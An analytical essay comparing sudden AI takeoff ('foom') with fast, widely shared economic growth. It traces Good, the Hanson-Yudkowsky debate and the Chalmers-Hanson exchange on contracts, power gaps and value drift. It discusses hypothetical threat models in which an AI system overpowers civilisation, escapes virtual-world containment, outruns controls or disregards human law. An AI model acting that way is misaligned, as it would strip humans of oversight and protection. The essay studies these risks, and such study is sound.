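# Sudden AI Takeoff and Fast Economic Growth: Are They Separate Worries?

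## What foom means, and how it differs from fast growth

"Foom" is an informal word for a scenario in which one artificial intelligence (AI) system, or one united group of them, grows so fast that it overpowers the rest of the world before others can respond. The word imitates the sound of an explosion, and writers on the risks of AI have used it since about 2008. It describes one possible form of *takeoff*, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In another possible form, AI speeds up the whole economy until world output doubles every few months, but the new wealth and power are spread across a great many firms and owners. Either would upend ordinary life, and people who worry about one often borrow their reasons from the other. Whether those reasons apply to both depends on what foom consists of and how much of it would also occur under fast growth.

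### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument behind both foom and fast growth is older than the word "foom". I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave an early form of it in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Good thought the main difficulty would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to a human baby would cost many times more, and getting from there to a baby Newton only a little extra. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. At that stage, which he guessed would come in 1978, Good expected "an explosive development in science", with major advances in medicine every month. According to a note, "explosive" meant far faster than anything yet seen in any science.

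The better-known version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. The flyingpenguin post *Good 1964* reprints his note on the talks and the central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This loop, in which AI does the research that produces its successor, is now called *recursive self-improvement*.

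Good's argument does not show that a machine able to design a better one would start a runaway series of improvements, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last. He also gave no reason to expect the explosion to happen in one place. In the 1962 essay he supposed that the machines would find it economical to communicate, perhaps so closely that it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. He did want a single machine in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because he feared that rival machines would come into conflict. But he presented this as desirable, and he would have had little reason to recommend it if he had expected one machine to outrun all the others automatically. One can therefore accept all of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion without believing in foom.

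### The debate of 2008

The claim about place became prominent in late 2008, when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated it on a blog. Their posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Yudkowsky reasoned from the history of what he called optimization, the production of designs that would almost never arise by chance. Natural selection built the human brain. Human brains then produced science and technology, and knowledge made further knowledge easier to get, but nobody used that knowledge to rebuild the brain itself. Yudkowsky compared this to spending the interest on a bond every year, and an AI that could rewrite its own methods of thought to using the interest to buy more bonds. He granted that such self-improvement can stall. Eurisko, a program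 that could modify its own rules of thumb, made a few improvements to itself and then stopped making progress. But he thought it very unlikely that an AI would keep improving itself at a pace people would find comfortable, because that would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. So he expected a "fast, local increase in capability", where fast meant weeks or hours. By the end, the AI would be so far ahead that it could quickly produce technology that would take people decades, probably including molecular-scale machinery.

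Yudkowsky remarked that most people who rejected this scenario objected to the word "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He said Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers would be unusually good at helping people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing, but it did not go on to take over any industry. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

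Hanson applied the point to AI by distinguishing a system's *architecture*, its few most important and least modular features, from its *content*, the many small features that can be added piece by piece. If AI systems improve mostly by gathering content, and developers keep to common standards so that they can share or buy what others have made, then the whole AI sector "might grow very quickly", but it is hard to picture one project racing far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky replied that AI systems of different design could not easily trade what they know, because even a concept they shared, such as that of an apple, would in effect be stored in different languages. Hanson thought this was an artefact of a research culture in which everyone starts afresh, and he expected commercial developers to converge on standards as they had with earlier technologies. Neither could settle the matter with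 evidence from an existing AI industry, since there hardly was one in 2008.

Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he believed Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he based his low figure on how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big jumps. Records of the best locomotive of each period show a fairly smooth climb. Citations to academic papers are spread in much the same way in every field, and the few most-cited papers account for a small part of the total. Hanson conceded that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, was a lump, though no bigger than others in seventy years of computing. This is decent evidence about innovation in general,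 but it tells us less about a machine that redesigns its own thinking, because Yudkowsky disputed whether such a machine belongs in the same class as locomotives.

Hanson wrote in 2008 that the next great transition would take a few years at most and would leave the economy doubling every week to month. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), introduces the 2008 debate to newcomers by saying that Hanson foresaw a gradual change, like the agricultural or industrial revolutions, in which various people improve various technologies over decades or centuries. Alexander is right about the various people, but the pace he describes is misleading.

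### What the word bundles together

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who doubts that foom will happen, has given the most explicit definition of it. Barnett says foom occurs if, while humans are still mostly in charge, a single agentic AI (one that acts on its own plans and goals) or an agentic collective of AIs quickly becomes much more powerful than the rest of civilization combined. "Quickly" means that others, including other AIs, either fail to notice until too late or cannot stop it even if they want to. "Much more powerful" means that the AI could beat everyone else in a straight fight without much risk. The definition excludes cases where an AI takes over after earlier, weaker systems have already made humans obsolete.

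That exclusion is debatable, because a runaway process would work the same way whoever was governing at the time, and leaving out the late cases makes foom less probable by definition. But Barnett's treatment of speed improves on "weeks or hours", because it measures speed against the ability of other people and machines to respond. Under this definition, a takeover that nobody could halt would count as foom even if it lasted two years, while a week in which every firm in the world doubled its output would not.

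The word "foom" usually combines four properties: the growth takes little calendar time, it breaks with the earlier trend, it happens inside one project, and the growing system's values change along the way. Barnett's definition does not mention values. The fourth property comes from Yudkowsky's scenario, in which, as Hanson summarised it, the values an AI shows when weak are a poor guide to its values when strong. This matters because people can test an AI only while it is weak. If those early tests were a good guide, its makers could correct a *misaligned* system, one pursuing goals they did not intend and would reject, before it became dangerous.

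A process can have one of these properties without the others. For example, bacteria in a flask can grow fast, doubling every half hour, but a student can predict from the first few doublings when the food will run out. No single cell outgrows the rest, and the bacteria have no values that could change.

Farming was one of the sharpest breaks from trend in history. By Hanson's figures, the human population began to double a hundred times faster than before. But growth was still slow in calendar time, since each doubling took a thousand years, or more than ten lifetimes.

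Engelbart's team is an example of concentration in one project. It had a long lead in a powerful technology and used its own tools to make better ones. But growth never took off, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

Finally, values can change a great deal without a sudden gain in power. Most people's ancestors from a few centuries ago would dislike many of the changes their descendants have made to the family's religion and customs. Those changes took generations and happened across whole societies.

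Yudkowsky distinguished an AI's power from its values. When Hanson wrote as if an AI that dominated its competitors was therefore "unfriendly", Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than any other might not kill people or order them around. So growth can be fast, sudden and local without ending badly. Yudkowsky's scenario was frightening because it combined an AI whose values nobody had been able to check with a world in which nobody could resist it.

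Hanson expected two parts of foom, a short calendar time and a break with trend, but rejected the idea that it would be concentrated in one project. It takes a little arithmetic to work out how short a time he had in mind.

### Doubling times and the eras of growth

The *doubling time* of a growing quantity is how long it takes to double. If that time is *T* years, the quantity grows each year by a factor of 2 to the power 1/*T*. A doubling time of 15 years gives a factor of 2 to the power 1/15, or about 1.047, which is growth of 4.7% a year. A doubling time of one year is growth of 100% a year. A quantity that doubles every three months doubles four times in a year and ends it sixteen times as large, which is growth of 1,500%. Economists who write about AI tend to call growth in world output *explosive* once it passes 30% a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 2.6 years.

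Hanson divides the human past into eras, each with a roughly steady doubling time. The forager population grew from ten thousand to ten million in about a million years. That thousandfold increase is ten doublings, or one about every 100,000 years. Farmers doubled their numbers, and the economic capacity to support them, about every 1,000 years. Over the last century of industry, the world economy has doubled about every 15 years. The last row of the table below shows a hypothetical next era that doubles every three months.

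| Era | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 100,000 years | 0.0007% | 660,000 years |
| Farmers | 1,000 years | 0.07% | 6,600 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | 100 years |
| Next era, by extrapolation | 3 months | 1,500% | 20 months |

The step from foraging to farming cut the doubling time by a factor of 100, and the step from farming to industry cut it by a factor of about 67. Dividing today's economic doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives roughly two months and three months, hence Hanson's phrase "every few months or less". His 2008 estimate of a week to a month came from an earlier version of the same extrapolation, which also counted the first animal brains, some 600 million years ago, as the start of an era. The expected date of the next era depends on a separate assumption, that each era lasts for a comparable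 number of doublings. If so, the industrial era has already had about that many, and a new era should begin within a century or so. Hanson thinks AI is the most likely cause.

The inference is based on only a handful of transitions, and the human eras in the table provide just two ratios. It assumes that whatever made the earlier jumps similar in size will also determine the size of the next one. Hanson projects from the data without a theory of why the jumps should be alike. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, Hanson put the probability of that between a quarter and a half.

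Yudkowsky's own doubt was whether a trend would hold after its causes changed. He said Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, may be a safe bet for the next few years because the people and methods behind it will be much the same. But extending it past the arrival of machines that think a million times faster than human engineers assumes that the trend will stay the same even though what produces it has been replaced. In that case, he would trust a rough causal argument more than a precise curve, even though the argument shows only that progress should speed up.

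The entrepreneur Liron Shapira pressed the objection harder in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023). Hanson had just restated his forecast of a transition lasting roughly a decade, followed by an economy that doubles every few months or faster. Shapira said he could see the trend but not the rule for inferring the forecast from it. If someone asked whether a single 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity, we would work out the energy released and its effects. We would not object that the economy has never changed course in minutes and that past transitions took far longer. Shapira suspects that nobody can tell when an economic trend applies to a case without first reasoning about the mechanism, and that this reasoning already answers the question. On his view, historical averages help correct a known bias, such as underestimating how long a project will take. He does not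 think they justify predicting the future from the past in general, or that three earlier eras can constrain a new kind of mechanism.

Hanson answered in the comments that Shapira had appealed only to uncertainty and offered "no other basis for estimating such rates." He added that the doomsday scenario needs several further assumptions, each unlikely in advance. He also thought the argument was circular. Shapira kept invoking one dominant and extremely intelligent AI, but such an AI would exist only after it had surpassed all the others, so its intelligence could not explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. Shapira responded to the demand for another basis by arguing that the space of possible AIs contains fairly simple designs that can plan their way to almost any outcome, and asked why the path from today to the first of them should be long.

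I do not think either side wins this outright, and the reasons are worth separating.

Shapira's reply gives a reason to think that AI could go very far, but Hanson is right that asking "why should it be long?" does not estimate how fast it will get there. That doesn't make Hanson's own figure a good one, since a projection from two ratios can be the best available and still deserve very wide error bars. The bomb example shows that growth trends are irrelevant to a single destructive event, but Hanson and Shapira disagree about whether advanced AI will resemble one. A new mechanism might also bring growth that is slower than Hanson's series, just as it might bring faster growth. The objection therefore weakens Hanson's number without giving any reason to rule out an economy that doubles in months.

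Even if Hanson is right about both how fast growth would be and how widely it would spread, the speed would make it somewhat harder for rivals to stay close in size. If two firms grow at the same rate and one is six months ahead, the leader is about 2% larger when they double in size every 15 years, four times as large when they double every three months, and 64 times as large when they double every month. The gap stays small only if copying and trade also speed up, so that a lead of six months shrinks to one of days. Hanson expects leaks of information and common standards to do much to shorten leads, as he believes they did for farming and industry, where the winners' advantage was far smaller than when one form of life displaced every other on Earth.

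If growth is widely shared, no single system ever overpowers the rest, and there is no foom. The world still changes as much in twenty months as the industrial economy did in a century, with machines far more capable than any human at work throughout it. Hanson later told the philosopher David Chalmers that doubts about whether law and contracts could protect people in such a world make sense under foom but do not follow from fast growth alone. Would such fast, widely shared growth also bring about what people fear from foom?

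## The exchange between Chalmers and Hanson

Chalmers, who is best known for his work on consciousness, gave a talk on Good's intelligence explosion at the 2009 Singularity Summit and developed it into a long journal article. Hanson wrote a commentary on the article, Chalmers replied to that and 25 other commentaries, and Hanson responded on his blog. Both men expected that minds far more capable than today's humans would probably exist within centuries. They disagreed about whether contracts and law could protect people from such minds, and later about the assumptions behind Chalmers's doubts that they could.

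### The argument from AI to AI++

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out Good's reasoning as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where the argument failed. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Slightly simplified, the premises are:

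1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were the last two, where people or machines choose not to continue.

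Chalmers supported the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate closely. The second premise depends on what he called an extendible method, an easily improved way of making intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction does not qualify, since getting better at it does not make children more intelligent. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so a machine built in either way should soon have a more intelligent successor.

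The third premise describes the intelligence explosion. If the first AI+ exceeds its makers in intelligence by a certain ratio, and each machine can build a successor that exceeds it by the same ratio, the series will eventually reach superintelligence. This requires that a gain in intelligence always bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the 49th in the series is over a hundred times as intelligent as the humans who began it. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% above the human starting point.

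Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this sort. He still thought a 10% gain would probably lead to one of more than 10% in the next round, because small differences in design ability among humans seem to have large effects. His example was Alan Turing, who could design a computer, and an average person, who would design nothing of importance. The example shows that a modest advantage can matter a great deal once, but the thesis requires this to hold in every later round. In his reply to the commentaries, Chalmers was a little disappointed that nobody had focused on this thesis, since he suspected that his argument largely depended on it.

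Even if the thesis is true, it does not settle how long the explosion would take. Forty-nine rounds of improvement last almost a century if each takes two years, and less than a year if each takes a week. To get from "eventually" to "soon after", Chalmers added that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the human brain. He loosely defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. He considered both estimates conservative, and thought it would not be unreasonable to read "soon after" as within years. He noted that some people would say days for the last step.

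Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from what he called a speed explosion. If computers double in speed for every two years of work their designers experience, and the designers run on those computers, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months. At that rate, an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years, though physical limits would stop the process before then. Chalmers thought either explosion could happen without the other, and in the 2010 article he used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, with or without a speed explosion.

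### Four places for humans

Chalmers listed four possible places for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation means that people and machines have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world. He compared this to a society that shuts itself off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority means that people share a world with machines superior to them. He doubted that this could work, because the machines would almost certainly function far faster than people, and he thought it might make human lives much less significant. He preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves by enhancing their brains or by copying the brain's workings into a computer. The last part of his article discussed whether such a copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

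Which of these happens depends heavily on what the machines value. Chalmers expected disaster, by human standards, if a powerful AI+ or AI++ had the wrong values. He thought people could not expect to survive in the long run even if the system valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence. He was more hopeful about machines derived from human brains, since they would begin with human values.

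For other machines, Chalmers suggested precautions. People might give the first AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating successors, leaving time to study each generation before allowing the next. He called this a "cautious intelligence explosion". People might also keep early systems inside a virtual world, although he thought an AI++ that could communicate with people and wanted to leave would find a way out.

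Chalmers had already disagreed with Hanson in a footnote. Hanson had argued in 2009 that it is more important for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers replied that an AI much more powerful than people, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

### Machines as the next generation

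Hanson first responded in April 2010. As he recalled in *Chalmers Reply #2*, he complained that people's natural obsession with how much robots' values differ from their own distracts them from worrying effectively. He recommended that humans and machines keep the peace with each other through the same institutions that keep the peace within each group.

In a later commentary of about 3,000 words, Hanson made two complaints about Chalmers's article. The first was that superintelligence needs no special argument, because past trends should produce it if they continue. He said that on many mental tasks, today's civilisation is already as far ahead of the people of 100,000 years ago as those people were ahead of a mouse. He counted the abilities of the whole civilisation, including its machines, because curing all diseases or ending poverty would depend on those and not on what one isolated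 person can do. If growth sped up again, as he thought it had with farming and industry, another change of the same size should take only a few more centuries.

Hanson's second complaint was that the conflicts that worried Chalmers were not new. Generations alive at the same time compete for resources, and older generations want younger ones to stay loyal to their religion, customs and moral rules. Hanson saw the fear that machines will treat people badly as a case of the first conflict, and the fear that they will have the wrong values as a case of the second. He could do so because he used "descendants" loosely, to mean anything that comes from us and resembles us in form and details. He acknowledged that, in the extreme, a new generation might exterminate an old one.

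Hanson's remedy was for courts to strictly enforce two kinds of contract. Retirement contracts would let people save while they are productive and draw on the savings once younger people or machines are far more capable than they are. Bequest contracts would let them pay later generations to preserve particular loyalties. Hanson pointed out that the old can pay a great deal because of interest, since a sum left at 3% for two centuries grows about 370-fold. The law enforces few such bequests because people dislike the idea of "dead hands" controlling the living, so his proposal would require changing the law as well as enforcing contracts more strictly.

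This offers an answer to the remark about ants. Ants have no contracts with us, and ignoring them does not harm our dealings with one another. Hanson hoped that contracts between people and machines would become so embedded in ordinary legal practice that breaking them would cast doubt on every other contract. Machines would then hesitate to cheat people for fear of damaging a system they also relied on. This would work only if machines found it difficult to treat contracts with people as a separate case, but it would not require people to be strong or machines to be kind.

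Hanson compared his plan with Chalmers's ideal of AI systems that people could prove would always have benign values and create only successors with benign values. He thought enforcing contracts was "a far easier, safer and more workable approach". The comparison is a little lopsided, because Chalmers had said it would be optimistic to expect such proofs and recommended getting the first generation's values as nearly right as possible without them. Hanson accepted that contracts might not work in every scenario.

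### The gap in power

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers said he was surprised by the complaint that his conclusion was too weak to matter. He thought Hanson had overlooked its claim about how soon superintelligence would come. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, so another three centuries would add 90 points, which might amount to AI+ but not AI++. Economic and cultural growth was more powerful, but by Hanson's own account it had taken 100,000 years to produce an advance comparable to the step from mouse to human. Hanson expected a similar advance within centuries, and Chalmers objected that "he gives no argument for this enormous speed-up."

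This is a little unfair to Hanson, who had offered his extrapolation from past eras of growth. Chalmers may also have underestimated how much growth the present pace would bring. By Hanson's figures, the economy doubled about once under foraging, five times under farming and seven times in the last century of industry, or about a dozen times in the last 100,000 years. If the world economy continues to double every 15 years, it will double 20 times in the next three centuries. So if growth is measured by the size of the economy, it could match that of the last 100,000 years without speeding up. But an economy also grows when its population does, and one a million times as large could consist of people no more intelligent than today's. Neither Chalmers nor Hanson gave a way to convert economic output into intelligence, so this part of the dispute stayed open.

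Chalmers then raised two problems with using contracts between humans and AI+ systems, both of which he attributed to "the enormous differences in power" between the two. First, humans might not have enough to offer, since a machine that could gain more by taking what it wanted would need a very large payment not to. Second, the machines might have little reason to respect the existing human legal system, and without some legal system, a promise of payment is worthless.

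In his view, whether these problems could be overcome depended on the machines' values and motives. If these were sufficiently like ours, humans might have something to offer the machines, and the machines might have a reason to keep the law stable. Even that was "far from clear", he said, as encounters between indigenous and invading human societies tend to show. If the machines' values were different, evidence about human behaviour would be a poor guide to how they would behave. So even someone who relied on Hanson's contracts would have to ensure that the values of AI systems fell "within an appropriate range".

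This last step damages Hanson's case more than the complaint about missing arguments for a speed-up. Hanson had offered contracts as an easier alternative to controlling values. If contracts work only with machines whose values are already suitable, people still need a way to control values, though perhaps less exactly than they would without contracts. But the step depends on the gap in power, and Chalmers did not explain how that gap would arise. Hanson asked him about it next.

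### Hanson's challenge

Hanson's blog post *When Is “Soon”?* quotes Chalmers's reply and places the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky "a few years ago", which dates the post to around 2012. Hanson pictured foom as an apparently harmless machine in a basement that grows powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. Chalmers seemed to be talking more generally about AI++ arriving within centuries. Hanson thought this generality was an illusion, because when pressed about contracts Chalmers had appealed to a difference in power that makes sense in foom but "much less sense if we are just talking about speeding up civilization's clock."

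Hanson used "a faster clock" to mean that the same kinds of events would happen in the same order, only closer together. Descendants would gradually become more capable and live faster lives, with shorter gaps between generations, until 300 years contained as much change as the last 100,000. He granted that the first and last of these generations would differ enormously in power. But people had always differed in this way from their remote descendants, who had always had little reason to do what distant ancestors wanted. He argued that conflict had stayed manageable mainly because consecutive, overlapping generations had roughly comparable power, and much less because they shared values.

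Suppose that each generation is twice as capable as the one before, so that generations twenty steps apart differ by a factor of about a million. Shortening a generation from thirty years to one does not by itself change either ratio, and Hanson saw no reason why neighbouring generations in a fast future should be worse at managing conflict than those in the past. He anticipated the objection that more generations would be alive at once, and answered it with a thought experiment about people who preserve their brains and wake up many generations later.

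Hanson argued only that a great deal of growth in the next few centuries would not by itself make contracts and other traditional ways of handling conflict between generations useless. He accepted that there might be scenarios in which people should care about their descendants' values, and that they need not be fully satisfied with the traditional ways. He concluded that people like Chalmers should either admit that they were focused on foom or explain why similar concerns arise in very different scenarios.

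Hanson also argued in the post that a forecast of AI++ "soon" is not very informative until someone says what it will come sooner than. He compared it to a doctor telling a patient that a cancer will kill soon. The patient cares whether it will kill before researchers find a cure, or before the patient has finished raising a family. The patient might not mind the cancer going ten times faster than expected if the search for a cure went a hundred times faster.

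Hanson still held to the comparison in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022). In a passage reproduced in the forum post *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he likened common worries about AI to worries about letting in too many immigrants, or about giving the young too much freedom to change inherited traditions.

### What Chalmers assumed

Hanson's challenge is fair only if Chalmers's doubts about contracts depend on foom. They might instead depend on a large gap in power, however it came about, or on the possibility that machines will have values of a different kind from ours.

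Several passages support Hanson's suspicion. In the reply, Chalmers defined a singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", which is closer to foom than his 2010 wording. His cautious explosion is a way to slow the process, so he evidently thought it might otherwise be fast. His advice about virtual worlds mostly concerns containing dangerous systems before they get out. And when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would stop anyone from building more AI+ until people understood the risks, Chalmers warned that a single rogue project could break away before the nanny was ready.

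But "rapid" has to be read alongside the time limits he gave. An increase over decades is rapid compared with the evolution of the brain but extremely slow compared with a weekend. The reply repeats these limits a page or two after the definition and adds only that tighter readings are possible. The definition describes each generation of intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, which could happen in a thousand competing firms. It does not mention one project getting ahead of the rest.

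In his 2010 article, Chalmers considered a world with more than one AI+. He thought that an AI+ that greatly values creating still more intelligent machines might well make a singularity inevitable if it were the first AI+. If it came later, it "may be subject to controls from other AI+", and they might block the path to AI++. Under foom, no other system could control the leader. His main objection to the AI Nanny also assumes competing AI projects: a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it was finished someone would have an ordinary system one level higher. Chalmers's argument does not assume foom, though he took it seriously as one possibility and aimed some of his precautions at it.

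Chalmers was worried about power as well as values. He said that human experience would be a poor guide to machines with different motives, and his example of a system that values science and is neutral about people does not depend on how fast the system appeared. But when he explained why contracts might fail, he began with the difference in power. The earlier footnote also describes an AI that is much more powerful than people and has different values. Both conditions matter, because a machine with bizarre aims but no more power than an ordinary company could still find it worthwhile to pay its debts and obey the courts.

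The comparison with indigenous and invading societies is the clearest evidence that Chalmers's argument depends mainly on the gap in power. He used it to warn about the favourable case, in which the two sides have similar values. Invaders and the people they invaded were all human, and both had customs about property and promises, yet the stronger side often took what it wanted. The invaders were usually numerous and sometimes rivals, and their advantage had built up over centuries, so it did not require anything like foom among them. Chalmers's words therefore best support the second reading, that he assumed a large gap in power, however it came about, and thought the machines' values would determine how they used it.

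In the same comparison, the people being invaded faced a much stronger society all at once, because it had developed somewhere else. There were no intermediate societies between the two sides, each only slightly stronger than the last. Hanson's descendants do form such a series, and Chalmers did not explain why machines that developed step by step inside human society would come to face humans as invaders did. His terms make this harder to settle. He attributed "enormous" differences in power to AI+, which by definition only has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Perhaps he was using the label for everything above that line, including AI++. Or perhaps he expected AI+ to become AI++ so quickly that the difference hardly mattered, which would make Hanson's suspicion more plausible.

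Hanson was therefore right that the reply lacked an explanation, but wrong to infer that only foom could supply one, because his own commentary had suggested another. He wrote that future conflicts between generations might differ from past ones because longer lives or faster growth might increase the number of generations alive at once and how much their peak abilities differ. If so, a large gap could open between living people and the newest machines without any one machine leaping ahead of the others.

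Chalmers defines "soon" as "within decades", which supports the same conclusion. That is a long time compared with the weekend in Hanson's basement scenario, but short compared with a human life. A person who was thirty when the first AI+ appeared could still be alive, with much the same brain, when the first AI++ appeared.

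## Does the comparison with human generations survive a speed-up?

Nobody has lived through a change on that scale. No one who knew the first farmers survived to deal with an industrial state, so peace between generations has never had to last through so much change within one lifetime. Whether it could do so depends on what sustains it, and on how much of that would remain if machines sped up and people did not.

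### What keeps the peace between generations

Hanson thinks younger generations don't rob older ones mainly because the two have similar power. People of thirty-five cannot easily rob people of fifty-five, who are about as clever and usually richer. By the time the older generation is weak, a third has grown up, and it may treat the middle generation the way that generation treated its elders.

Children begin with almost no power. As Hanson pointed out in his commentary on Chalmers, this leaves each new generation at the mercy of the one before, and adults use those years to teach it language, manners and loyalties. In old age, the older generation comes to depend on the younger. People have evolved enough concern for helpless relatives to keep the species going, although they have killed infants and the old in severe shortages.

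Hanson thinks shared values mattered much less than power. If "values" means religion and custom, he has a good case, since many children have given up their parents' religion and still looked after their parents. But those children felt hunger, affection and fear of punishment much as their parents did. Courts can govern nearly everybody because nearly everybody would rather keep their money and stay out of prison.

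The generations also need each other. The old own many of the houses and firms, and the young do much of the work that makes them worth owning. Both live under the same law, which Hanson considers the most important thing for people to share with machines. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, he compared humans living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly want neighbours who respect their property. Hanson expected humans to have a long and prosperous future if robots kept the peace with humans using the same law they used among themselves.

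### Three kinds of speed-up

In his challenge to Chalmers, Hanson imagined 300 years that contain as much change as the last 100,000. Change would then be about 333 times faster than its earlier average, so the amount that once took a 30-year generation would take about 33 days.

Suppose everyone speeds up equally, perhaps because people have become copies of human brains running on fast computers. An 80-year life then shrinks to about 88 days. Each person still overlaps with two or three generations, brings up children and grows old while those children are in their prime. Everything that kept the peace before is still there, and Hanson is right that the same events would happen closer together.

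Now suppose that only the machines speed up. A biological human still lives for 80 years, long enough to overlap with nearly 900 generations of machines and see about 26,700 years' worth of change. That is more than twice the time since people began to farm. Each generation of machines may be very close in power to the next, but the human soon falls far behind. If each generation is just 1% more capable than the last, a human who starts level with the machines faces machines nine times as capable after twenty years, and about 7,000 times as capable after eighty.

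The factor of 333 exaggerates the contrast with the present, because it compares the future with an average over 100,000 mostly slow years, and industrial societies already change much faster than that average. Under Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every three months, growth would be 60 times faster than now, and a generation's worth of it would take six months. Growth like that could not last a lifetime, since the 320 doublings in 80 years would multiply the economy by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But even ten years of it would contain twenty generations' worth of growth, with the economy quadrupling in each, so the human would still lose touch, though in fewer and larger steps.

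Under foom there is no series of neighbours, even among machines, and Hanson agrees that the familiar methods look insufficient there.

| What keeps the peace | Everyone speeds up | Only machines speed up | Foom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of similar power | Holds | Holds among machines, soon fails for humans | Fails |
| The old raise the young while they are weak | Holds | Humans raise only the early machines | Lasts only while the system is weak |
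| Similar inborn motives | Holds | Depends on the first designs and on later drift | Nobody can check |
| Mutual need | Holds | Lasts while humans have something worth buying | Fails |
| One legal order | Holds | Lasts while machines gain by including humans | Fails |

The second row doesn't show that machines and children start differently. A child starts as a baby however able its parents are, so older people have a long period in which they can safely shape each generation. A new machine, however, can start with everything its predecessor knew. People can train and test the early machines, but later ones may be stronger than any human as soon as someone switches them on.

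### Brains preserved in plastic

Hanson saw that a speed-up would mean more generations living at the same time, and he tried to show that this need not matter. He asked readers to imagine that the industrial revolution never happened and the economy still doubles only every thousand years, but people can preserve brains and revive them long afterwards. A tiny fraction of each generation does this, and they wake at various times over the next thousand generations. At 30 years each, those generations span 30,000 years, in which the economy grows about a billionfold. People from very different eras therefore live together, even though growth never sped up. Hanson asked whether this would suddenly make conflict between generations unmanageable, so that the present generation had to ensure that no later one ever had the wrong values.

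Hanson has shown that a wide range of ages and abilities does not by itself make a society as a whole fall apart. The people who run it still have neighbours of similar power, and a few people who wake after sleeping since the distant past cannot disrupt their arrangements.

The sleepers' own position is much worse. They depend on strangers whom they cannot force to do anything, and who may decide not to wake them at all. Anyone about to enter the plastic has good reason to care what later generations will value and whether they will respect old contracts. If only machines speed up, every biological human is in the sleepers' position without having chosen it. Humans would also have a harder time catching up, because sleepers have human brains and might catch up with the people around them after some schooling, while a human could not catch up with a society of fast machines.

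The size of the economy in the example does help Hanson. An economy a billion times larger could keep every human in comfort with a tiny share of its output, so the machines would need some reason to honour people's pensions, but not a strong one.

### How small losses add up

Values, like power, can change enormously through many small steps. Suppose each generation passes on 99% of its values to the next. After 300 generations, about 5% of the original values remain (0.99 to the power 300), even if no generation rebels against its makers. At 30 years per generation, this takes 9,000 years, and nobody sees more than a little of the change. At 33 days per generation, it takes 27 years, so someone who helped train the first machines at thirty could, before turning sixty, have to deal with machines that keep a twentieth of what she taught them.

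The calculation assumes that every value is equally easy to lose and that nobody ever repairs a loss. Human societies do repair some losses, for instance by going back to a written constitution. In his commentary on Chalmers, Hanson suggested that machines might preserve values better than people do, because they could copy minds directly instead of growing each one from infancy, or could write their values down explicitly. If 99.9% of values survive each step, about 74% are left after 300 steps and 41% after 889. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the rate of loss, which nobody can yet measure for machines that design machines.

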